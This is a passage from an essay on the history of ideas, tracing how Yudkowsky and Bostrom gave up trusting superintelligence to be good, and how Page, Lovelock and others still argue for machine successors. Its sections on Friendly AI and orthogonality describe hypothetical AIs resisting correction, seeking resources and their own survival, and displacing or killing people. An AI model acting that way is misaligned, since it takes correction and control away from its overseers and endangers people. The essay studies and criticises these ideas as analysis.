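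The member who argued hardest against this posted as den Otter. He wanted people to upload themselves gradually into computers, keeping some control as they went, and in September 1999 he told Yudkowsky that he was "betting everything on a force that, once released, is totally beyond your control". Yudkowsky replied that if no goal is more rational than any other, den Otter could program an AI to serve him, and if some goals are more rational, superintelligences may all converge on them. He also accused den Otter of putting too much faith in "the essential benevolence of the Universe", even though he himself had been more certain that the Powers would be ethical than that the sun would rise.

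The dilemma fails because a mind could be capable of having any goal without its programmers knowing how to give it the one they want. Yudkowsky knew about this difficulty and warned in his comment on Vinge that an order to serve humans is no use if the machine can come to take "serve" to mean "exterminate". He concluded that it was safer not to impose goals at all. He thought a machine that started with no goals and reasoned its way to them would go inert if its reasoning went wrong. It might, but a mind that reasons badly can also form a false belief about what is valuable and then pursue the wrong thing with great energy.

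By March 2000 den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. Although Fabulich objected to the bet, he did not think a ban could work. Yudkowsky's plan began with a better programming language and a really good debugger, and Fabulich asked whether den Otter meant to ban debuggers. Fabulich thought AI was bound to arrive eventually, though den Otter might upload first if he put enough obstacles in its way.

By then Yudkowsky had his own list for singularitarians. Its charter, *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), says that members want to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". It excludes philosophy, ethics and the question "Whether a future is desirable in principle", and sends anyone who wants to discuss these back to the Extropians. The charter calls the excluded questions "entirely legitimate", and leaving them out was partly a way to keep a working list short. But it also meant that the people most eager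 to build a superintelligence had a meeting place where they were not supposed to discuss whether to build one.

### Minds that nobody can predict

Another common view on the list was that nobody can predict anything about superintelligences. In August 1998 Sandberg remarked that some members would dismiss Tipler's case for a kindly final mind on that ground. If that view is right, it is equally a reason to dismiss Yudkowsky's belief that the Powers would be ethical.

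Yudkowsky believed both that superintelligent beings would be incomprehensible and that they would be ethical. *Staring into the Singularity* was meant to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". That same season, he told the mailing list that mortals had no business with problems that could arise only once transhumans existed, because the Powers would find them simple. About two weeks later, he said that whether the Powers would be ethical was one of these problems, and that all anyone needed to know for now was the answer, "of course".

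The two views are not quite contradictory. A schoolboy who can't follow a mathematician's proof can still expect the theorem to be true, because he knows that mathematicians try to prove true things. But to predict that an incomprehensible mind will do good, we would have to know that it is trying to, which we were told we couldn't know. By 1998 Yudkowsky had seen the problem. *Singularity Analysis* says that when he called the Powers ethical, he had not realised that he "hadn't the faintest idea" what the word meant.

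The bet then became more useful to him, since it seemed to let him decide what to do without a prediction, though it doesn't really. Bostrom observed in his comment that if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we couldn't anticipate the effects of our actions. The same applies to making it come sooner. Sandberg had complained that talk of unpredictability ends discussion the way "It is the Will of God" does, and Hanson, who quoted him, thought it had stopped a great many clever people from thinking past a certain point.

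Sullivan doubted that the Powers would be incomprehensible. He thought that a person with enough time and data could follow whatever they worked out, as a slow computer can run any program that a fast one can. Yudkowsky replied that a brain with about 10^14 synapses could never represent a process that needed 10^18 states, even if its owner copied out every step by hand. The disagreement mattered because Yudkowsky had also written for Hanson that if the Powers exterminated you, their reasons would be so compelling that you would agree to die if you were as intelligent as they were. On Sullivan's view, people could at least ask to see those reasons, whereas on Yudkowsky's they would have to take them on trust, even though any killer could make the same claim to victims he considered stupid.

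### Brin on Teilhard and Tipler

Of the thirteen commentators, only the novelist David Brin mentioned Teilhard and Tipler. He placed the Singularity in a long tradition he called techno-transcendentalism, the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill. He included Marxism, eugenics and the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s in the same tradition. He said some people were still big fans of Teilhard's idea that we will all combine into one almost godlike being, and that Tipler described such a destiny too. Brin had never found this appealing, at least in the version where the great being absorbs everyone and then thinks one thought at a time. He preferred the idea in his own novel *Earth*, where people remain individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness.

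That is much closer to Teilhard's own noosphere, where persons unite without merging. Brin had rejected a popular simplification of Teilhard and then arrived at something like the original on his own, or perhaps through an influence he had forgotten.

Brin also gave a reason much like Teilhard's for expecting the Singularity: "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He said weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that we were all doomed unless sanity and wisdom grew rapidly. But our great need for wisdom doesn't make its growth likely. Teilhard had made the same mistake about humanity's survival.

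Others in the discussion expected less. Although Max More spoke of benevolent superior beings, he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, so it would have to work at the pace of the economy around it. On Wright's theory, this dependence is moderately good news for as long as it lasts. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that superintelligent machines might not compete with us at all, just as humans and bacteria can both be considered the dominant species on Earth.

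Vinge admitted that Yudkowsky's comment moved him, and took this as a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and very nearly inevitable, and Vinge observed that many successful ideologies have combined claims of goodness and inevitability, whether or not the claims were true. His observation also applies to Spencer and Teilhard. Vinge added that both claims are sometimes true together, so he recommended watching what happened.

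### Citing, arguing and borrowing the scenery

A citation would be the plainest evidence that Yudkowsky took any of this from the cosmologies, but in his own accounts of where his ideas came from, he credits other things. In December 1996 he said that he drew his view of the Singularity from his experience of being much better than other people at some mental tasks and much worse at others, "and not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he credits a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*, where he read one sentence about a coming singularity and knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

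Moravec's ideas did reach Yudkowsky, who grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book by Ed Regis in which Moravec is a leading character. When Freeman worried that people revived in the far future would be little more than pets, Yudkowsky began his answer with "Two words: Moravec Transfer", meaning Moravec's robot surgeon. But he was borrowing a surgical procedure by which people might survive among the Powers, which had no bearing on whether the Powers would want them to.

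Yudkowsky mostly rejected the cosmologists' arguments, rather than using them without acknowledgement. Tipler derived the kindness of the final minds from game theory, and Wright derived human decency from evolution and mutual advantage. *Singularity Analysis* puts both evolution and game theory on a short list of foundations that superintelligence "will definitely" eliminate. It also marks as "Not plausible" the idea that our world exists as a continuing fulfilment of the ultimate good. Nor did Yudkowsky think that the universe guaranteed anything. When Lyle Burkhead asked in 1999 whether the Singularity was inevitable, Yudkowsky answered "Absolutely contingent", because self-copying machines might eat the planet first. He thought a species either reaches the Singularity or eventually destroys itself, depending on its own actions.

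Yudkowsky came closest to an Omega in January 1999, when he described objective morality as an unknown physical object that "motivates superintelligences". This resembles Teilhard's divine centre, which draws minds toward itself. But Teilhard's Omega had been at work since the first atoms, while Yudkowsky's object would move only minds already clever enough to detect it and played no part in creating them.

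Yudkowsky's writing shares some imagery with these cosmologies. He wrote of the "Final Dawn" and the "Techno-Rapture", and said that every species in the cosmos passes through savagery, civilisation and science into Singularity unless it dies on the way. In 1996 a correspondent summed up his position as wanting "only Powers ascribed to Omega". He replied that this was "absolutely correct", though his explanation was about smarter minds inventing still smarter ones and did not use the word "Omega". The shared imagery is weak evidence of influence, because he could have taken it from Christian pictures of the end of the world or from science fiction.

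The rest of the list knew Tipler's theory but did not share a faith in it. In July 2000 an Italian writer named Formenti called extropianism a religious movement that aimed at an "omega-point-deity". One member guessed that he meant the superintelligence that would emerge from AI, and Michael LaTorra had to explain who Tipler was and what he had claimed. A few days later another member called Tipler a crackpot. The most favorable response came from Steve Nichols, who defended Tipler, or at least mavericks in general, but said in the same message that "this singularity thing" sounded about as scientific as the rapture.

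Yudkowsky's belief about humanity's cosmic role is easy to confuse with his belief about moral truth. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) says that our role in the cosmos "is to become or create our successors", as it is for every other technological species among some ten billion trillion stars. Someone could accept this and still expect the successors to be evil. Yudkowsky's argument for trusting the Powers relies instead on the belief that clever minds discover what is right, and it would be equally strong or weak in a universe with almost no history and a single computer.

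The cosmic role became important to Yudkowsky when he stopped promising that anyone would survive. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he wrote that humanity was certain to die out within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater, giving meaning to all our dead ancestors". Parents have accepted death for lesser reasons, but they usually know something about the child, whereas Yudkowsky had just concluded that he didn't have the vaguest idea what a superintelligence would want.

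## Why Yudkowsky and Bostrom rejected trust in cosmic progress

Yudkowsky began to lose confidence in superintelligence when he thought about who might oppose it. By 2000 he believed he had proved that building one was right if anything was, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to fight over it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a 2008 blog post about his own mistakes, he recalls wondering whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless, and thinking that Brian Atkins, who had provided the money to start the Singularity Institute, probably would.

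Yudkowsky answered that if life is meaningless then nothing is right, including respecting anyone's preferences. But people who wanted to live would still have a motive to back a rival project, and their opposition might stop the superintelligence from doing good if life did have meaning. He also disliked taking Atkins's money for something Atkins might regret. So he decided to work out a fallback morality for the AI in case it found no objective one.

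This did not require Yudkowsky to give up his old argument, since he could be sure that a machine would be good and still want to reassure people who doubted it. By his own account, the work changed his mind. He now had to ask how a programmer would put any morality into a machine, and he could no longer leave the details for the machine to discover.

### Where the search would come from

Yudkowsky (2001) gave his first long answer in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. "Friendly AI" was his name for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. In a footnote, he explains that he had to stop relying on objective morality when he realised that, even if one exists, a mind may need "a certain amount of seed content" to find it.

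Suppose you send a robot into a house to fetch the most valuable thing there. It can weigh and photograph every object and look up its price, but it can't tell when it has succeeded until somebody decides whether "valuable" means the highest price or what the owner would save from a fire. A cleverer robot would apply either test faster, but it would still need somebody to choose the test.

A superintelligence looking for moral truth would need some way to recognise it, and if nobody has supplied one, it is hard to see where the machine would get it. A believer in moral truth can reply that astronomers found out what the stars are made of without knowing the answer beforehand, but astronomers had a test, because a wrong theory of the stars predicts the wrong light. The machine could study human beings and learn what they think is right, but it would then need a reason to treat their opinions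 as evidence about what to do, and not merely as facts about humans. People hardly notice this difficulty because they start with sympathy and a dislike of arbitrary treatment. Yudkowsky had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would search for morality much as he did.

Readers often asked Yudkowsky whether an AI would serve its own goals instead of humanity's. "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" he answered. He argued that selfishness is complicated machinery that evolution built into animals, and that it will no more appear in a program spontaneously than pizza will grow on a palm tree. This is a fair answer to people who assume that machines will be as selfish as we are, but it applies equally to the assumption that machines will be kind, which Yudkowsky himself had recently held, because sympathy is complicated machinery too.

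He proposed that the AI treat goodness as something outside itself that it only partly knows, and its programmers' statements as evidence about it. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's description of goodness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the AI gives the plan an 81 per cent chance of being good. Such a machine has a reason to let people correct it, because a better description would lead to better plans. A machine whose goal was to satisfy its present description would resist correction, because its corrected self would stop pursuing that goal.

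Yudkowsky recognized that the design works only if the programmers build the AI to take their word as evidence. He wrote that people really want "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", and he conceded that without one Friendliness is, in an ultimate sense, unstable. He also kept some of his earlier style, describing the AI near the end as "a messenger to send on ahead to find humanity's destiny".

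In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he had not yet admitted being wrong in any important way, and thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. This is a little hard on himself, since in the 2001 text he already accepted that objective morality might be impossible and that some outcomes could be better than others even then. But he is right to criticize his plans, because he had discovered that AI could be dangerous and still argued against regulating it and meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

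### Intelligence as steering

Yudkowsky dates his final break to some time after he wrote a 2002 paper on how natural selection had produced human intelligence. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says with some embarrassment that the break came from a science fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes, though the effect had no mind and had not evolved. This gave him a third example, after natural selection and human intelligence, of something that pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything of this kind an optimization process.

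This changed Yudkowsky's view of intelligence. He had regarded it as an admirable quality that would naturally accompany other admirable qualities. He now regarded it as the ability to steer toward a goal, and a process can steer well toward any goal. A better satellite navigation system takes you more reliably to whatever destination you enter, whether a hospital or the edge of a quarry.

Yudkowsky also thinks his 1997 design would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". The reason seems to be that the machine's interim goal was to prepare for a real goal it had not yet found. Computers and energy are useful for almost any goal, so it would have kept collecting them. Since it had no way to recognise the real goal, it would never have stopped preparing, and it would have used the atoms in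 people's bodies too.

Yudkowsky also found a flaw in his old bet, which ignored the possibility that life is meaningless because every outcome would then have a value of zero. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he points out that the outcomes would cancel out just as well if each had a value of 100, since only differences in value affect a decision. The argument therefore justifies ignoring only the case in which all outcomes are equally good. People who would rather live are not in that case, even if life has no objective meaning.

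He identifies a worse mistake in the same post, which was to assume that whatever could compel any mind to act must be what people mean by "right". Suppose that every mind that understood a certain theorem came to want to count grains of sand. Counting sand would then be universally compelling, but it would still be a waste of a life. And it may be right to comfort a frightened child even though some possible minds would never be moved to do it.

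### Asking humanity instead

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to say what a superintelligence should do if it could not be left to find out for itself. He began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this would not help Fred by giving him box A. Yudkowsky said that Fred's volition, meaning what he wants in the sense that matters, is box B.

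Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence work out the volition of humanity as a whole. He defined this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were better people by our own standards, and had grown up together for longer. The machine would act only where these improved wishes agreed. If they were too chaotic to predict, it should shut itself down safely. He meant the proposal as a starting point that humanity's improved wishes could then replace. His own opinion of it was still changing, and he noted in the text that parts of it had become obsolete within two days.

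Yudkowsky argued that the machine would need a satisfactory procedure for working out people's wishes before it could look for a better one. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he wrote. This applied the lesson of 2001 to a new plan, and it is why he put so much weight on the first procedure. He warned that an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces, because that would satisfy the goal it had actually learned.

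The proposal leaves room for moral truth. If there were a moral argument that any open-minded person would accept on hearing it, the machine would find it by predicting what people would come to believe. Yudkowsky thought such an argument unlikely to exist but did not rule it out. The proposal would fail, however, if there were a moral truth that people would reject no matter how much they learned. A committed moral realist may think that possible, but would then have to explain how anyone could discover such a truth.

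Yudkowsky still believed in moral progress. He thought that humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he wanted the machine to predict which of our present customs would horrify our descendants as slavery horrifies us. He kept a modest version of the claim that greater intelligence brings greater goodness, limited to minds that start with human feelings. He wrote that extrapolating our wishes would bring out what is best in human nature, but added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part."

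By December 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected an unfriendly AI to be the default outcome. He thought researchers with shallow insights would build a machine that improved itself haphazardly. Its values would drift until it became clever enough to protect them, and then stay fixed. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a plan to take everyone's wishes into account was still Yudkowsky's own idea of a good outcome, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that cutting a pie into equal shares is not morally the same as seizing all of it. That distinction is right, but Hanson's objection is still a serious one against anyone who proposes to divide the pie without being asked.

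### Beetles bred for small families

Yudkowsky also attacked the idea that evolution can be trusted to produce good things. In blog essays in 2007 and 2008, he argued that natural selection has neither foresight nor kindness. It spreads whatever leaves more copies now, even if that leads to disaster later.

The biologist William Hamilton described an extreme case in 1967. Suppose a gene on a male's Y chromosome disables all his sperm that lack a Y. He has as many offspring as other males, but they are all sons, and they all carry the gene. The gene therefore passes on about twice as many copies per father as an ordinary Y does. As it spreads, females become scarcer each generation until the population has none. Selection never favours the ordinary Y because the species is about to die out.

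As for kindness, Richard Dawkins pointed out in *River Out of Eden* (1995) that a gene that numbed gazelles while a predator was killing them would spare them enormous pain. Selection would not favour it, because a dying gazelle will have no more offspring whether it suffers or not.

Some biologists had once been more hopeful. V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals limit their own breeding so that their group will not exhaust its food. But an animal that cheats leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so restraint tends to disappear within each group. Restraint could still win if groups of cheats died out fast enough and restrained groups replaced them, but this requires rather special conditions.

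Michael Wade created such conditions in the laboratory with flour beetles and published the results in 1976 and 1977. In each treatment he kept 48 populations and started each one with 16 adults. After 37 days he counted the adults. In one treatment he founded the next 48 populations with beetles from the largest populations, and in another with beetles from the smallest. In a control treatment, every population founded one successor, so no group had an advantage. He repeated this for nine rounds.

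Selection between groups separated the treatments within three or four rounds, and at times they differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. But the beetles selected for small populations had not learned restraint. Wade's follow-up tests traced the differences partly to changes in how many eggs the beetles laid, how fast they developed, how much they weighed and how often they ate one another's young.

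Yudkowsky made this result famous among people who worry about AI. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he wrote that the adults had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". However, flour beetles eat eggs and larvae even without this selection, cannibalism was only one of several traits that changed, and the paper he cites does not seem to report a preference for females. His main point still holds. Selecting for small populations did not produce considerate parents, because such selection favors any trait that keeps numbers down, including cannibalism.

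The control beetles are even less encouraging, because their average population fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, although nobody selected them for small populations. Competition between individuals was enough to cause this decline. A beetle that eats another's egg gets a meal and removes a rival, but the population shrinks.

Wade's beetle experiment is evidence against the hope that a process will give us what we had in mind because we approve of its direction. Even Wade, who controlled which groups survived, got fewer beetles by whatever means happened to be available. The experiment doesn't show that evolution never produces kindness. Evolution produced human sympathy, and Wright can still point to the transitions in which cells or insects came to share a fate. The experiment also doesn't show what a very intelligent mind would want.

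### Bostrom's "Panglossian" view

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what evolution might do to minds in the future. He described a "Panglossian" view, which holds that evolution's record so far gives us good reason to expect biological, cultural and technological evolution to keep going in desirable directions. The name comes from Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that this is the best of all possible worlds.

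Bostrom doubted that past progress was good evidence of a trend. The path from bacteria to people may have depended on a great deal of luck, and we would be looking back on a successful path however rare such paths are. But he was more interested in what might happen if the trend was real and continued. He described two futures in which life becomes ever more complex and capable but loses everything that makes it worth having.

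In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people have uploaded their minds into computers. Just as companies often pay specialists to do their accounts better and for less, uploaded minds might hand over arithmetic, then language, then planning to specialised programs that they share with others. Minds that did this would outcompete minds that did everything themselves. If the most efficient arrangement of such programs was not conscious, the world might end up full of highly intelligent activity that nobody experienced. Bostrom did not claim to know that it would be unconscious, since competition would preserve consciousness if it turned out to be useful for thinking well.

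In the other future, the winners are conscious but miserable. People enjoy music, jokes, friendship and games, and Bostrom called beings with such things in their lives eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing. Our ancestors presumably acquired these tastes because they helped them survive or reproduce. Dancing, for example, could show a potential mate that the dancer was healthy. That advantage may not last. Minds that could inspect one another's programs would not need to dance to prove their fitness, and those that worked without a break might replace those that stopped to enjoy themselves.

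A very small advantage is enough. Suppose that minds that never play grow by 2.0 per cent per period, while minds that do play grow by 1.8 per cent, and that the workers start as 1 per cent of the population. There are then 99 players for every worker. In each period the ratio of workers to players rises by a factor of 1.020/1.018, so the two are equal after t periods, where

(1.020/1.018)^t = 99.

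This gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.020/1.018), or about 2,340.

| Periods | Minds that never play | Minds that play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,170 | 9% | 91% |
| 2,340 | 50% | 50% |
| 4,680 | 99% | 1% |
| 7,020 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

The players may not have lost anything by the time the two types are equal in number. If both types had room to keep growing, the number of players would have increased more than a billion billion times. Bostrom distinguished between losing a share of the world and disappearing from it, and someone who cares only that many happy beings exist could accept a smaller share. But no population can grow like that for long in a finite space. Once the total stops rising, a falling share means a falling number, and the players eventually die out even if nobody attacks them.

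This directly challenges the claim that more mind brings more goodness. Every step in the example could produce more intelligence, and the world would still get worse. It also counters Kurzweil's hope that people will stay safe by merging with machines, because the merged minds would face the same competition.

Bostrom proposed changing what evolution rewards. In the example, a tax that took about 0.2 per cent of the workers' numbers or wealth in each period would remove their advantage. The tax would have to apply everywhere and for ever, since a single untaxed colony would start the process again. Bostrom therefore thought that, if the fittest beings were not eudaemonic, the only remedy might be a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine.

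A singleton could also enforce a bad policy forever, with no rival left to correct it. People who fear this more than slow competition can reasonably object to controlling evolution this way, but their objection gives no reason to think that uncontrolled evolution will turn out well.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, so a mind's position on one does not determine its position on the other. A superintelligence might want to calculate the digits of pi or make as many paper clips as possible.

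Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. With this definition, the orthogonality thesis is close to obvious. A planner has one part that predicts the results of possible actions and another that ranks those results, and an engineer could improve the predictions without changing the ranking. Bostrom claimed only that "more or less" any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, because there are exceptions. A very simple mind could not have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a mind that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

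The orthogonality thesis does not require moral scepticism. It follows quite easily if David Hume was right that reason alone moves nobody to act, but Bostrom argued that it could hold even if Hume was wrong. If some moral beliefs necessarily motivated anyone who was fully rational, a machine could still be superb at prediction and planning without being fully rational in that sense, and it could still harm people.

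The orthogonality thesis rejects the claim that more mind must bring more goodness. It is compatible with the claims that cosmic history moves toward mind and that this movement will continue to superintelligence. But without the link between mind and goodness, those claims give no reason to expect a superintelligence to be good to us unless somebody separately makes it good. Bostrom added that minds with very different final goals would want many of the same things along the way, such as more resources and their own survival. A machine that wanted only to calculate pi could therefore be dangerous to people without disliking them.

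Taken strictly, though, the orthogonality thesis is weaker than its reputation, because it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are common. Almost any adult height can go with almost any weight, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Intelligence and goodness could be related in the same way, so that most very intelligent minds were good although some were not. We can infer almost nothing about a mind's goals from its intelligence only if there is no such tendency among the minds people are likely to build. Argument alone will not settle whether there is, but experiments on current AI systems may help.

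Yudkowsky believed that intelligence and morality tend to go together in humans. In a December 2004 email, he wrote that his parents and other annoying people had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about people, but that resisting this cliché had made him prone to the opposite mistake about machines, expecting intelligence to make them moral. If he was right about people, the mistake is a natural one, but the effect of intelligence on their morals may depend on evolved machinery that clever people share with everyone else and that an AI lacks.

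### Could minds still converge on moral truth?

A moral realist can accept everything Bostrom showed to be possible and still expect superintelligences to be good. On this view, moral reasoning is part of reasoning in general, so a mind that can work out truths about numbers and black holes that its makers never taught it should also be able to work out that suffering is bad. Humans evolved to have children, yet some of them went on to discover that they had duties to strangers and animals.

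The argument is strongest when it begins with pain. Someone with a toothache seems to learn that it is bad from feeling it rather than from a theory. If she asks why her own pain should matter more than an identical pain in somebody else, she may find no good answer. A superintelligence that could suffer might reason the same way, and it would be less likely than she is to be confused by selfishness.

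This is a respectable argument, and nobody has refuted it. But to support trust in a superintelligence, its defenders would have to show that some moral truths hold for every mind, and that a mind could find them from almost any starting point, even if it had no feelings, as would be usual in the unconscious future Bostrom describes. They would also have to show that finding these truths changes what a mind does, even if it already wants something else. Knowing that something is bad doesn't always stop someone from doing it, since a torturer knows that pain is bad for his victim and chooses it for that reason.

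The change would also have to come in time. If a machine discovered that killing was wrong only after it had killed everyone, the discovery would come too late to help us. And the moral truth would have to allow humans a place in the future. If each of these five steps is 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 33 per cent chance of holding. That chance is substantial, and a philosopher with more faith in reason could put it higher, but it is still a poor basis for building the machine before knowing whether the steps hold.

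Yudkowsky later held that good arguments for an action don't guarantee safety. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls realizing that even if he could prove a course of action was the best one, "Nature was still allowed to say 'So what?' and kill you."

### What caused the decline

Philosophical argument is the best-documented cause. In 2001, while he was still changing his mind, Yudkowsky wrote that even an objective morality might need seed content. His 2008 posts add the worry about Atkins and the story about the plot device. These later accounts deserve some caution, because he says he is unsure of the order of events, or even the year, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. But they fit the 2001 document well enough, since all of them describe him trying to specify a good machine and finding that intelligence would not do it for him.

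Bostrom's case is simpler because he never trusted in cosmic progress. In 1998 he was already arguing that a superintelligence would keep whatever fundamental values it had. His later papers generalized the argument and named it.

Evolutionary theory also played a documented part, though its influence is easy to exaggerate. Natural selection was one of the three examples from which Yudkowsky built his idea of an optimization process, and Bostrom's 2004 paper is entirely about evolution. But Yudkowsky's essays on beetles and the cruelty of selection came several years after his reversal. They show how he defended his new view, and he may have learned some of the material only after adopting it.

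The accelerating expansion of the universe gave people a good reason to abandon Tipler's theory, and Deutsch gave observations as his reason for doing so. Nothing in Yudkowsky's accounts suggests that the acceleration affected him. He went on trusting superintelligence for at least two years after astronomers announced it in 1998, and it gave him no reason to stop, since his argument never needed the universe to collapse. As a youth, he had guessed that morality, consciousness and existence itself were connected mysteries, and that solving them would take new physics, perhaps involving small loops in time. He gave this up because he decided that he had been confused, not because of any measurement.

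Distaste for religion is a plausible remaining cause, but mostly a conjecture. The people involved were largely secular and disliked being told they belonged to a cult, and the idea of a benevolent higher mind at the end of history sounds religious. Yudkowsky thought one advantage of his 2004 proposal was that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god". But his concern there was self-government, and he added that a god would be better than being dead. No source shows that he or Bostrom gave up a belief because it embarrassed them.

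Yudkowsky was still being compared to religious believers after he had spent years warning that superintelligence would probably be a disaster. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. People who shared Yudkowsky's worries did not avoid Omega Point theorists, either. Muehlhauser and Helm, who worked at his institute, published a 2012 chapter on the danger of machines whose goals differ from ours in a book that Steinhart helped to edit. They opened it with Theodore Roosevelt's remark that educating a person's mind but not his morals produces "a menace to society", which is roughly what Yudkowsky's parents had told him.

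It is harder to establish how much these arguments changed other people's minds. Some early singularitarians may have followed Yudkowsky, but the prevailing opinion in a movement can also change because new people join. Many who took up the subject after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 had probably never trusted cosmic progress.

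## Belief in good machine successors since 2015

Some people heard the arguments for worrying about AI and still expected superintelligence to be good. On 18 July 2015, a year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Google's co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk argued about AI at a party in Napa Valley, California. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, reports in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page held that if people let digital minds be free, "the outcome is almost certain to be good".

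Others have since defended such a view at length: James Lovelock, the scientist who originated the Gaia theory; the founders of effective accelerationism; and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards. They keep different parts of the old argument.

| | History moves toward mind | Superintelligence will come | More mind brings more goodness | Good for humans |
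|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Page** | Yes | Yes, in digital form | Yes, if digital minds are free | Not promised |
| **Lovelock** | Perhaps | Yes, soon | Not claimed | Yes, at first |
| **Effective accelerationism** | Yes, because of thermodynamics | Yes, sooner if people help | Growth itself is the good | Not promised |
| **Sutton** | Yes, in four great stages | Yes | Hoped for, not argued | Expected, since 2026 at least |

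Page and the effective accelerationists welcome the successors even if they displace humans. Lovelock expected people to be safe for a time. Sutton would welcome succession but also thinks people will enjoy what follows.

### Page and the charge of speciesism

Page does not seem to have published a defence of his view, so we rely on Tegmark, who likes him. Page's one recorded argument is that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that it should spread. The first half is plausible, since a program can survive a journey of ten thousand years and a human body can't. But being able to spread doesn't make digital life good. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that it wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Tegmark's account of the evening doesn't include an answer.

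Page himself feared that paranoia would delay the digital future and that the military might take over AI. The second fear is hard to reconcile with a general trust in intelligence, because a sufficiently intelligent military machine should also turn out good. Page could reply that he trusted only free minds, and that an army would not leave its machines free. That position is consistent, but he would be conceding that how people treat a mind affects how it behaves.

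Page also called Musk a "specieist", someone who treats a form of life as inferior because it runs on silicon. If silicon minds can think and suffer, the accusation has some force against anyone who thinks their material makes them worthless, but much less against someone who merely objects to dying. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, because people can defend themselves without thinking their attackers inferior.

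Alexander doesn't insist that the future must be human. He would be more willing to accept successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, cared about things like art and philosophy, and did not replace us by force. He thinks AIs of that kind won't appear by default. He also doubts Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with the machines. He compares merging to having a gun implanted in your arm, which surgeons could do but nobody wants. He also points to chess, where a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone for about ten years after a computer beat the world champion, but then the grandmaster stopped adding anything.

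### Lovelock and the need for a cool planet

In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an essay adapted from his 2019 book *Novacene*, Lovelock (2020) predicts beings that will design themselves, starting from the AI systems people have already built, and become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than us. He calls them cyborgs, though they would contain no flesh. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and on his Gaia theory living things keep the Earth cool enough to live on. He argues that the cyborgs will live here too, so they will need the organic world whether or not they feel goodwill towards it, and "Gaia will keep the peace". In a BBC Science Focus interview, *James Lovelock*, he calls the idea of robots taking over the planet "absolute nonsense".

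Lovelock's argument resembles Wright's view that people treat one another decently when they need one another, and it has the same limit, which is that the need may end. Lovelock acknowledges this when he writes that the cyborgs will need us "initially at least". American farmers once needed horses and mules, but the number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as farmers replaced them with tractors, though farmers had not come to dislike the animals.

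The cyborgs might not need organic life if they had another way to cool the planet, and Lovelock expected them to have one. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he thought they would probably use other kinds of geoengineering as well as preserving organic life. They might also leave Earth, as Moravec expected his machine companies to do for the free land in space.

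A worse difficulty is that the organisms that cool the Earth are mostly plants, plankton and microbes, while people have been warming it. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the Sun brightens by about 1 per cent every 110 million years, which adds 2.4 watts. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air since the eighteenth century already traps about 2.2 watts. So in under three centuries people have warmed the planet about as much as the Sun will in the next hundred million years. A cyborg that cared only about keeping the Earth cool would have good reason to keep the forests and might well want to get rid of people.

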